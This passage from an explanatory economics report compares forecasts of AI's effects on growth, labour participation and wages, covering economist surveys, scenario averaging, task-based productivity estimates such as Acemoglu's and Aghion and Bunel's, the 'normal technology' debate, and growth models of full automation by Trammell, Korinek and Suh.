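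The forecasts for work are more dramatic. The labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Economists expect it to fall to 58.3 percent by 2050 unconditionally, and to 55 percent if AI progress is rapid. Much of the fall comes from an ageing population, since they expect 59.2 percent even if progress is slow. The slow and rapid forecasts differ by 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

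Economists were also much less certain when they assumed rapid progress. For 2050, their typical 80 percent range ran from 1 to 7 percent for growth and from 45.5 to 61 percent for participation. At 45.5 percent, fewer than half of American adults would have a job or be looking for one.

### What happens when a scenario is averaged in

The arithmetic that connects a scenario to a single forecast is short. If p is the probability of rapid progress, then

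expected growth = p × (growth if rapid) + (1 − p) × (growth otherwise)

The economists' figures for the late 2040s are 3.5 percent growth with rapid progress, which has a 14 percent chance, and 2.5 percent growth overall. These figures imply growth of about 2.34 percent without rapid progress (0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.34 ≈ 2.5). If rapid progress instead brought 15 percent growth, roughly the rate in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, and nothing else changed, the average would rise to 4.1 percent (0.14 × 15 + 0.86 × 2.34 ≈ 4.1).

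| Chance of rapid progress | Average if rapid means 3.5 percent | Average if rapid means 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 14 percent | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 20 percent | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 50 percent | 2.9 | 8.7 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the survey reports medians, which do not average exactly as means do. Weighting the economists' median forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress (2.0, 2.8 and 3.5 percent) by the scenarios' average probabilities gives 2.6 percent, slightly more than the 2.5 percent they reported.

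In the middle column, the probability of rapid progress has little effect on the average growth forecast. This may help explain why two groups of economists made the same unconditional growth forecast for 2030 despite giving rapid progress different probabilities. The median was 10 percent in the main sample and 20 percent in a separate panel that answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. If rapid progress adds only about a percentage point to growth, doubling its probability should move the average by about a tenth of a point. In the right-hand column, the same doubling adds 1.3 points. Both surveys closed before most of the progress that AI companies reported in 2026, so the probabilities may well be higher now.

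The average of 4.1 percent is a poor guide to what would happen, because the person who holds these beliefs expects growth of either about 2.3 percent or 15 percent. A median would be even more misleading. Someone who gave 15 percent growth a 14 percent chance could correctly report a median forecast of around 2.5 percent, because the boom lies in the top 14 percent of outcomes. An unconditional median near the historical trend therefore doesn't rule out a belief in a small chance of explosive growth. Karger and colleagues also asked for a 90th percentile, where such a belief would show up. The median economist answered 5 percent for 2050, so few economists seem to hold it.

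Averaging growth rates also understates the economy's average size. After 20 years, an economy growing 15 percent a year is 16 times its original size, and one growing 2.34 percent a year is 1.6 times. With weights of 14 and 86 percent, the average is 3.7 times, but 20 years at the average growth rate of 4.1 percent gives only 2.2 times. Sytsma's results show the same effect. His two average growth rates would make Agent World about 2.1 times as large as Tool World by 2045, but the reported average is 3.55 times because a few runs with very high growth raise it.

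### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

One economist may forecast faster growth than another because she thinks rapid AI progress is more likely, or because she expects that progress to raise growth more. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected forecasts published since March 2023, such as Goldman Sachs's 1.5 extra percentage points a year. He concluded that the first reason matters more, writing in a line Karger and colleagues quote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, a sceptic who became convinced that the milestones would be reached would also expect very fast growth.

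Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which splits the spread of forecasts into parts. They fitted a curve to each person's low, middle and high forecasts, once for all futures together and once for rapid progress. From these two curves they worked out what each person's forecasts implied if progress is slow or moderate. They pooled everyone's curves and separated each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people.

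They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A sees a 40 percent chance of rapid progress and expects 8 percent growth if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B sees a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. The table compares this example with the real economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

| Source of the spread | Invented pair | Economists |
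|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8 percent | 78.7 percent |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1 percent | 16.1 percent |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11 percent | 0.3 percent |

Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from uncertainty. The disagreement is almost entirely about how AI of a given ability would affect growth, rather than how soon such AI will arrive. The pattern is the same for 2050 and for the other outcomes. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7 percent of the spread, and disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for 0.2 percent.

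This result depends on how much extra growth people expect from rapid progress. The share for disagreement about pace depends on how much people's probabilities differ, multiplied by the square of the gap in expected growth between rapid progress and the alternative. Among the surveyed economists that gap is about one percentage point, so even large differences in probability change their growth forecasts little. In the invented pair the gap is over five points, and disagreement about pace matters more than disagreement about effects. If the economists all expected a gap of 12 points and kept their probabilities, the 0.3 would grow 144-fold to about 43, against 16 for disagreement about effects. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who already expect enormous effects from capable AI.

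The conditional forecasts are stronger evidence against him. Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume AI that surpasses people at most tasks, and the median growth forecast was still 3.5 percent. Evidently, not all sceptics expect explosive growth even when they assume the technology.

The survey may understate the effects for several reasons. Its interface displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn answers towards past values. The pooled analysis capped growth at 10 percent to limit the influence of outliers, but this also hides the views of anyone who expects explosive growth. Respondents may also have imagined different levels of AI capability when they read "rapid", and the decomposition would attribute the resulting differences in their forecasts to disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this last problem but think it is small, because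 most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

Some of the 69 economists may also have accepted the rapid scenario on paper without thinking it through. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) says that after two years of work on the economics of AI, he felt he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that things would "go bananas". But lack of thought probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the economists spent a full working day on the survey and many gave specific reasons for expecting moderate growth.

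### Objections to scenarios

A scenario in which rapid progress puts millions of people out of work doesn't tell a finance ministry how much to set aside now unless it comes with a probability. A rough probability is often enough. If a measure costs $1 billion today and would save $20 billion in the rapid scenario, it pays for itself on average if that scenario has a better than 5 percent chance. About three-quarters of the surveyed economists gave it at least 6.7 percent, so most of them could support the measure without agreeing on an exact probability. When the break-even point is closer to 15 percent, the ministry needs a more precise one.

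Detailed scenarios also tend to seem likelier than they are. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has only a 33 percent chance. Readers often judge it by how well the steps fit together instead. *AI 2027* is open to this criticism. Modellers can reduce the problem by keeping only the few assumptions that drive the result, or by making people's probabilities add up to 100 percent, as Karger and colleagues did, so that nobody can rate every scenario as likely. Single forecasts avoid the problem but can lead to the opposite mistake, because a forecaster who has never pictured a future in detail may give it no weight.

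Using scenarios also means that someone has to choose them. Richey complains in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the two extreme lines on the Dallas Fed chart have no model, regression or even spreadsheet behind them. Wynne and Derr played those lines down in their text, but the lines attracted much of the attention. Thornhill opened a Financial Times column, *Who's right about AI*, with the extinction path. Moneywise reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic shared the chart and that a Deutsche Bank strategist built a client note around it.

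Funders may influence the choice too. Open Philanthropy, which helped popularise the idea of transformative AI, paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues and was among the donors behind Sytsma's report, though RAND says its donors have no influence over findings. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the Threshold 2030 conference. This funding doesn't make the results wrong, but it may help explain why extreme scenarios are studied so much. A single forecast also influences readers, since a chart showing only the 1.9 percent trend suggests that nothing else is worth planning for. Scenarios do less harm when their makers publish the model and include an unexciting path alongside the dramatic ones.

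Many economists worry most that modelling a company's claim makes it more believable. Richey expects hype from Silicon Valley but not from a central bank, and a reader who sees the Dallas Fed's name on a chart may never read the disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The worry is greater when a company publishes the scenarios itself, as Anthropic did with Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

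But modelling a claim can also weaken it. The economists in the survey assumed AI about as capable as the companies promise, and still forecast growth of only about a third of the 10 percent at the bottom of Amodei's range. If economists refused to model such claims, the companies' own growth figures would go largely unchallenged. Economists can avoid some of the unwanted endorsement by defining a scenario by what AI can do, without naming a company or deadline. The analysis would then still be useful if OpenAI missed its target of March 2028.

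## How does the general-purpose-technology approach reach moderate numbers?

Most published estimates of AI's effect on growth treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and don't assume that any company will meet a milestone. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), economists at the OECD, put most of the recent predictions between 0.1 and about 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year. Some economists reach such numbers by comparing AI with past technologies, and others by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the cost it saves.

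### Why electricity and computers took decades

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say that a general-purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. They think AI already does all three. Adoption is high and growing, models are improving quickly, and firms are developing related products such as coding assistants and specialised chips.

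The gains from general-purpose technologies tend to come late, because firms have to change how they work first. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, describe how this happened with electricity. In the early twentieth century, most factories still had the layout of a water mill, with one central shaft driving all the machines, so similar machines had to stand side by side along it. Electric power changed little as long as the shaft stayed. From the 1910s, about thirty years after electricity became available, small motors let each machine run on its own. Factories could then put machines wherever the work needed them, which led to the assembly line. Computers followed a similar course. The first commercial microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

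A new technology can even lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around the technology. Output drops to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The redesign is an investment, like building a machine, but the national accounts mostly leave it out. If all 100 workers produce 115 units the next year, measured productivity jumps by 28 percent. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. Weak productivity figures in the early years of AI are thus compatible with either a large later gain or no gain at all.

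Aghion and Bunel use the two historical episodes to forecast AI's effect on productivity growth. European labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year before the First World War, 3.1 percent in 1921–1932 as electricity spread, and 1.4 percent afterwards. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4 percent in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, then fell to 1 percent. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year (based on the European episode) or 0.8 (based on the American one) until the whole economy has adopted it.

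They expected the boost to begin around 2024, thirty years after machine learning gained ground in the 1990s. Counting thirty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the start in the 2050s. The size of the boost follows from assuming that AI resembles electricity or computers, so it isn't really evidence about AI either.

### From one task to the whole economy

The other method starts from individual tasks. Suppose that processing invoices accounts for 1 percent of all costs in the economy, and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 0.2 percent less. If s is a task's share of total costs and π is the fraction that AI saves on it, adding up all the tasks gives

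TFP gain ≈ s₁π₁ + s₂π₂ + … = (share of tasks affected) × (average saving on them)

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes in an economy whose markets work well. The elasticity of substitution doesn't appear in it because when costs change only slightly, shifting work between tasks barely changes the total.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this formula for the best-known low estimate. He built each of its two factors from two others:

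- **Share of tasks affected:** AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, and using it would be profitable in 23 percent of those. That makes 4.6 percent.
- **Average saving:** AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on these tasks, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of their total cost. That makes 14.4 percent.

Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The first draft had 0.71 percent, apparently because it used a labour share of 57 percent. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because early experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks with clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks brought the draft's estimate below 0.55 percent.

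In his 2024 Marginal Revolution post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen stressed that the draft's 0.71 percent was a ten-year total, and added that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible.

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and got almost exactly that, 0.68 points a year. The table replaces Acemoglu's inputs with theirs one at a time.

| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
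|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66 percent |
| Exposed tasks raised from 20 to 60 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Profitable share also raised from 23 to 50 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Labour saving also raised from 27 to 40 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Labour share also raised from 53.5 to 57 percent | 6.8 percent |

The largest difference is in exposure, the share of tasks that AI could affect. The 20 percent figure comes from a study that rated individual tasks. The 60 percent figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It isn't a share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel argue that the GDP share is probably similar. For the profitable share, both papers rely on a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in 23 percent of vision tasks at current prices. Acemoglu kept that figure, while Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises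 the share to about 50 percent within a decade. Their labour saving is higher because they average three experiments, including one in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu left out that experiment because it tested a very narrow task.

Letting prices fall is clearly more realistic than holding them fixed for ten years. The exposure figure is harder to choose, and Aghion and Bunel's full range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year reflects how limited the evidence was in 2024.

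### Other moderate estimates

The OECD's 2024 paper *Miracle or Myth?* modelled many industries that buy from each other, so that savings in one lower costs in the next. Its main estimates are gains of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. The labour productivity gain is larger because more productive firms also invest in more capital. A follow-up, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, varied the speed of adoption. It estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which specialise in finance and other knowledge-intensive services, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries such as Italy and Japan. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) put the American TFP gain at up to 0.9 points.

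The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has an estimate closer to Acemoglu's. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a comparison from an investment firm, lists it as 0.1 to 0.2 points a year at the peak. The estimated total gain is 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London bases his estimate on investment in software, data and research rather than on tasks. According to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted him as a speaker, he expects up to 1 point a year of labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

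| Estimate | Extra growth per year (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | TFP |
| Penn Wharton | 0.1–0.2 at the peak | Productivity |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula | 0.68 | TFP |
| OECD authors, 2026 (US) | up to 0.9 | TFP |
| Haskel (US) | up to 1 | Labour productivity |
| OECD, G7 follow-up (US and UK) | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel, history | 0.8–1.3 | Labour productivity |

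Some of the spread comes from mixing estimates of labour productivity with estimates of total factor productivity (TFP). In the 2024 OECD paper, labour productivity gains are about one and a half times TFP gains. At that ratio, Aghion and Bunel's TFP gain of 0.68 points becomes roughly 1 point of labour productivity, which is about the same as Haskel's figure and within the range Aghion and Bunel got from history.

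These effects are moderate only compared with growth of 15 percent a year. Another 0.68 percentage points would increase American TFP growth by about two-thirds.

### Updating the inputs

Most of the inputs in Acemoglu's estimate and in Aghion and Bunel's come from research published in 2023 or early 2024. The exposure figures reflect what researchers then thought AI could help with. The savings figures come from experiments in which people used early AI assistants for writing, customer service and programming. The profitable share reflects what computer vision cost at the time.

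Capability has changed most since then. AI agents now complete whole projects that used to take a professional a day or more, as the rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows, so the labour saving on some tasks could be well above 40 percent. Costs have also fallen quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, which cuts the cost of running a model of given ability by two-thirds. In Aghion and Bunel's fastest case, costs halve each year, which makes AI profitable in about 80 percent of exposed tasks. Using that share and keeping their other inputs the same gives 1.1 points a year. But firms also pay to fit AI into their systems and to check its work, and those costs may fall much more slowly.

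Adoption suggests a smaller revision. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. That is nearly a third of the 4.6 percent Acemoglu expected after ten years, a little over two years after his first draft. But Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on total productivity still appears small.

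Anthropic has used records of how people use Claude to estimate the savings. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that these estimates give 0.7 to 1.8 points a year in Acemoglu's accounting framework. People tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the savings on those tasks are probably larger than the savings on all exposed tasks. Even so, given what economists know in late 2026, the formula supports a figure near or above Aghion and Bunel's much better than it supports 0.07.

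The formula can also give a large answer. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers change the inputs, includes the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. In the extreme one, AI affects 30 percent of all work and cuts the cost of each piece of that work by about 55 percent (0.8 in logarithms). With labour at 60 percent of costs, the formula gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent in six years, more than twice what Aghion and Bunel expect in ten.

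### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights each task by its present share of costs, so a product that nobody makes yet has no weight. An economist who used it in 1900 would have missed antibiotics and air travel. The formula also misses any new drug or service that AI makes possible.

The approach also leaves out automated research. Cheaper production raises output to a higher level and then stops adding to growth, whereas a faster flow of ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. Aghion and Bunel omit this effect because they couldn't quantify it. For example, AI can propose millions of new materials, but laboratories still have to test them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that a paper on the macroeconomics of AI shouldn't exclude the most important channels, and argues that giving each scientist more computing power could by itself double productivity growth. The objection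 is fair, but the claim about doubling needs separate evidence.

Some omissions make the estimates too high. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large technology companies control the data and computing power that new AI firms need, and could keep competitors out. They think similar dominance helps explain why growth slowed after the computer boom.

The formula is also a first-order approximation, which becomes inaccurate when changes are large. If a share s of costs falls by a fraction π, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the exact gain in a simple economy where labour and capital can move freely between tasks is

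[(1 − s) + s(1 − π)^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ)) − 1

(At σ = 1 this becomes (1 − π)^(−s) − 1.)

| Change in costs | Formula | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 percent of costs fall by 14.4 percent | 0.66 percent | 0.67 percent | 0.69 percent | 0.72 percent |
| 50 percent of costs fall by 90 percent | 45 percent | 82 percent | 131 percent | 216 percent |

The approximation is nearly perfect for changes as small as Acemoglu's. It is still close in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where their full model gives a TFP gain of 13.4 percent and multiplying the inputs gives 14.4 percent. For changes up to that size, the choice of inputs affects the result far more than the approximation does. When half of all costs fall by 90 percent, the approximation misses much of the gain, and the answer depends heavily on the elasticity.

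### AI as a "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for slow effects without a growth formula. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, separates four stages. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms decide to adopt the products, and use then spreads through the economy as organisations and laws adjust. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect transformative effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't imply that the effects will be small.

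Better models don't remove the limits at the later stages. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but almost a year after it released "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Some gains also cancel out. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to do more work, the dispute may cost as much as before.

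In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution" and expected jobs to become radically different. He argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but said the framework holds only "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide had acknowledged in a footnote that self-improvement would make the thesis more likely to be wrong. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists an August 2026 essay with two case studies suggesting that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan made his case again in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

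*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. A hospital may spend years buying a tool that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can start asking ChatGPT about treatment plans without anyone's approval. AI fits into almost any job with little preparation, the paper says, because it is so general and in some ways so like a human colleague.

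The evidence on doctors' use of AI is less clear than this suggests. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The researchers must have asked different questions or surveyed different kinds of doctors. AI's effect on GDP depends on how much work it does across the whole economy, so a few eager users matter only if others copy them or lose business to them.

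The AI Futures Project has a better argument about AI companies themselves. These companies have expert users and little regulation, so the usual barriers to diffusion hardly apply to automated AI research. The group expects AI self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI that can help overcome the barriers elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan now allows the same exception, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes it harder to dismiss. But faster research at Anthropic doesn't by itself change how a hospital or a court works, so large economic effects within a few years would still require unusually fast adoption.

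theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can, only better. If it will, then almost by definition no jobs will be left. That may be right about the long run, but it leaves out how long employers would take to hand the jobs over.

### General-purpose does not mean moderate

Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't settle how large its effects will be. Steam power was one too, and the Industrial Revolution is the standard by which people judge whether AI is transformative. Filippucci and colleagues note that general-purpose technologies have often brought periods of faster growth. Carollo and colleagues put AI in this category and think it will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

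Moreover, Acemoglu's formula would work equally well for a technology that isn't general-purpose, such as a better dishwasher. Of the three characteristics of a general-purpose technology, the formula by itself includes only wide diffusion. It can include continued improvement if the economist raises the inputs over time, as Aghion and Bunel did to account for computing costs, but it leaves out the further inventions that AI prompts. The low result therefore comes from assuming that AI will affect few tasks and save little on each.

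The historical record gives better support for moderate effects. The economics blog Conversable Economist summarises Charles Jones's observation that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. None of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. This fits the temporary booms that Aghion and Bunel measured, because growth fell back after each one. But each of these technologies took over a limited part of human work, so the record is weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly all of it.

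In the past, the economy may have needed a series of new general-purpose technologies to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, growth without AI would fall below that rate as the gains from older technologies ran out, and part of AI's contribution would only offset the decline. Adding AI's full contribution to a no-AI path of 2 percent would then overstate growth.

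## What happens to growth and wages in models where AI can do nearly all work?

Electricity and computers made workers more productive, but firms still needed workers. An economy can turn part of its output into more machines but not into more people, so each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. A delivery firm with ten drivers, for example, gains little from an eleventh van. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, including driving, the firm could buy an automated driver with each new van, and the diminishing returns that hold growth down would largely disappear.

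Most models in which AI can do nearly all work imply faster growth and a shrinking labour share. They differ on how much faster the economy would grow and on whether wages would rise or fall.

### Growth when machines can build machines

Suppose machines do all the work, so that twice as many machines produce twice as much. Then

growth = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

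Suppose an economy invests 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear and tear each year. If its capital is worth 3.5 years of output, each dollar of capital produces about 29 cents of output a year, and growth is 0.25 × 0.29 − 0.05, or about 2 percent. If its capital is worth only one year of output, each dollar produces a dollar a year, and growth is 20 percent.

Machines do all the work in both cases, so full automation alone doesn't determine the growth rate. Growth also depends on how much people save and how much machines cost relative to what they produce. Trammell and Korinek interpret output per unit of capital as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. A robot that can build a copy of itself in a few months allows very fast growth, while one that needs many years barely makes up for its own wear. Houses and roads produce little each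 year relative to their cost, so an economy that still needed many of them would grow more slowly.

Growth speeds up if technology keeps improving. Suppose that in the economy growing by 2 percent, each dollar of capital produced 2 percent more every year. Output per dollar would double in 35 years, and the capital stock would then be growing by 9 percent a year. This is explosive growth in the strict sense, because the growth rate keeps rising, but it would take decades to look dramatic.

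### Nearly all tasks, or all of them?

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a simple model in which machines do a share α of all tasks and people do the rest. In the long run, output per person grows at the rate

g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology. With g at 1 percent, output per person grows by 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 3 percent when they do two-thirds and 20 percent when they do 95 percent. Automation multiplies the effect of better technology because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again.

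This model fits history badly. Machines have taken over more and more tasks since the Industrial Revolution, but American growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore turn to a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other. As machines make some goods cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on those goods and a larger share on whatever still needs human work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It may help explain why farming, which machines transformed, is now a tiny part of GDP.

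In one example, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Machines end up doing almost everything, but growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of national income. An economy in which AI did 95 percent of the work could therefore grow by 20 percent a year or by about as much as today. Its growth rate would depend on how well the automated tasks can substitute for the other 5 percent, and on how quickly firms automate.

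### Automating production, research or both

In a 2026 survey in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek consider separately what happens if machines take over production, research or both.

Automating production is usually enough for rapid growth if machines become good substitutes for workers throughout the economy. Limited natural resources would slow growth, but perhaps not by much at first. Resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If that share stayed fixed while machines took over everything else, capital's share would rise from about a third to 95 percent. By the formula above, growth would then be more than ten times as fast.

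The effect of automating research alone is less certain, because new ideas tend to get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that implies technology grows a third as fast as the population in the long run. If machines did the research but production still needed people, it would grow half as fast. With population growth of 1 percent a year, technology would grow 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33. Progress would be faster than this at first, as capital poured into research, and that period might last long enough to produce machines that could take over production too.

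If machines do both, output pays for research and research raises output. Growth then becomes explosive if

ξ / (1 − α) > β

Here α measures how strongly output responds to extra capital, ξ how strongly research responds to it, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose ξ is 0.5 and β is 1. When α is one-third, the left side is 0.75, which is too low for growth to explode, but when α is two-thirds, it is 1.5, which is high enough. The left side rises without limit as α approaches 1, so once machines have taken over production, even a modest role for them in research is enough to make growth explode.

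In these equations, output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could do that, so the result means only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that the growth rate settles down in an economy where AI can do all production and all science. Output still grows faster than computing power, because some of the computing goes into better technology. In his model, computing power grows at a constant rate however rich the economy becomes, whereas Trammell and Korinek's explosion depends on higher output paying for ever more machines. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a richer economy could keep expanding its computing power faster and faster.

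### Korinek and Suh's path to full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how output and wages change as the economy moves towards full automation. It defines AGI as AI that can perform every task people can.

They break jobs into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. Adding up numbers takes almost no computing, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. Growing computing power raises the limit on how complex a task machines can do. Either a person or a machine can do the tasks below this limit, and only people can do those above it.

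The scenarios differ in how many tasks lie far up the ranking. The 5-year and 20-year horizons come from a 2023 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
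| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 percent a year under business as usual. In both AGI scenarios growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. Korinek and Suh calculate that figure as

(0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

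Each unit of capital produces 0.50 units of output a year, and the depreciation rate is 0.10. People's impatience to consume is 0.04, and their dislike of uneven consumption over time is 2.

These numbers imply that people save 56 percent of output (0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18). If they saved 25 percent, the same machines would give growth of only 2.5 percent. People in the model save so much because capital returns 40 percent a year after depreciation, but real households might respond differently. Trammell and Korinek note that saving could rise as income shifts from workers to owners of capital, who currently save more, or stay low if most capital belongs to retirees who want to spend it.

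### Why wages can collapse before machines do everything

Automation pushes wages up by letting plentiful machines do more of the tasks, which raises output and makes workers in the remaining tasks more valuable. It also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Korinek and Suh find that for a given stock of capital, wages first rise and then fall as automation advances.

The fall ends when so few tasks are left for people alone that some workers go back to tasks machines can also do. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine. If K/L is the amount of capital per worker, this happens once the automated share of tasks reaches

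(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker, which puts the threshold at 82 percent. Doubling the capital raises the threshold to 90 percent. The table shows wages calculated with their formula for both cases, with the starting wage set at 100.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with starting capital | Wage with twice the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61 percent (start) | 100 | 146 |
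| 70 percent | 83 | 156 |
| 80 percent | 44 | 119 |
| 90 percent | 36 | 37 |
| 100 percent | 36 | 36 |

Korinek and Suh describe what happens to wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation. At 80 percent automation, wages fall by more than half without extra capital but rise by 19 percent if capital doubles. At full automation, extra capital does not raise wages, which end up almost two-thirds below their starting level.

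The size of that final drop is unreliable because it depends on Korinek and Suh's assumption that one unit of capital does exactly as much as one unit of labour in every automated task. Korinek himself, writing with Trammell, points out that other assumptions would fit today's data equally well and give a different wage after full automation. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise a robust result, but think the later fall depends on exactly how the transition happens.

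### When wages keep rising

If some tasks always remain beyond machines, wage growth depends mainly on the pace of automation. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, long-run wages grow fastest, by 18 percent a year, when firms automate 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation outpaces the supply of new capital and slows wage growth. If firms automate more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages fall to the return on machines and stay there.

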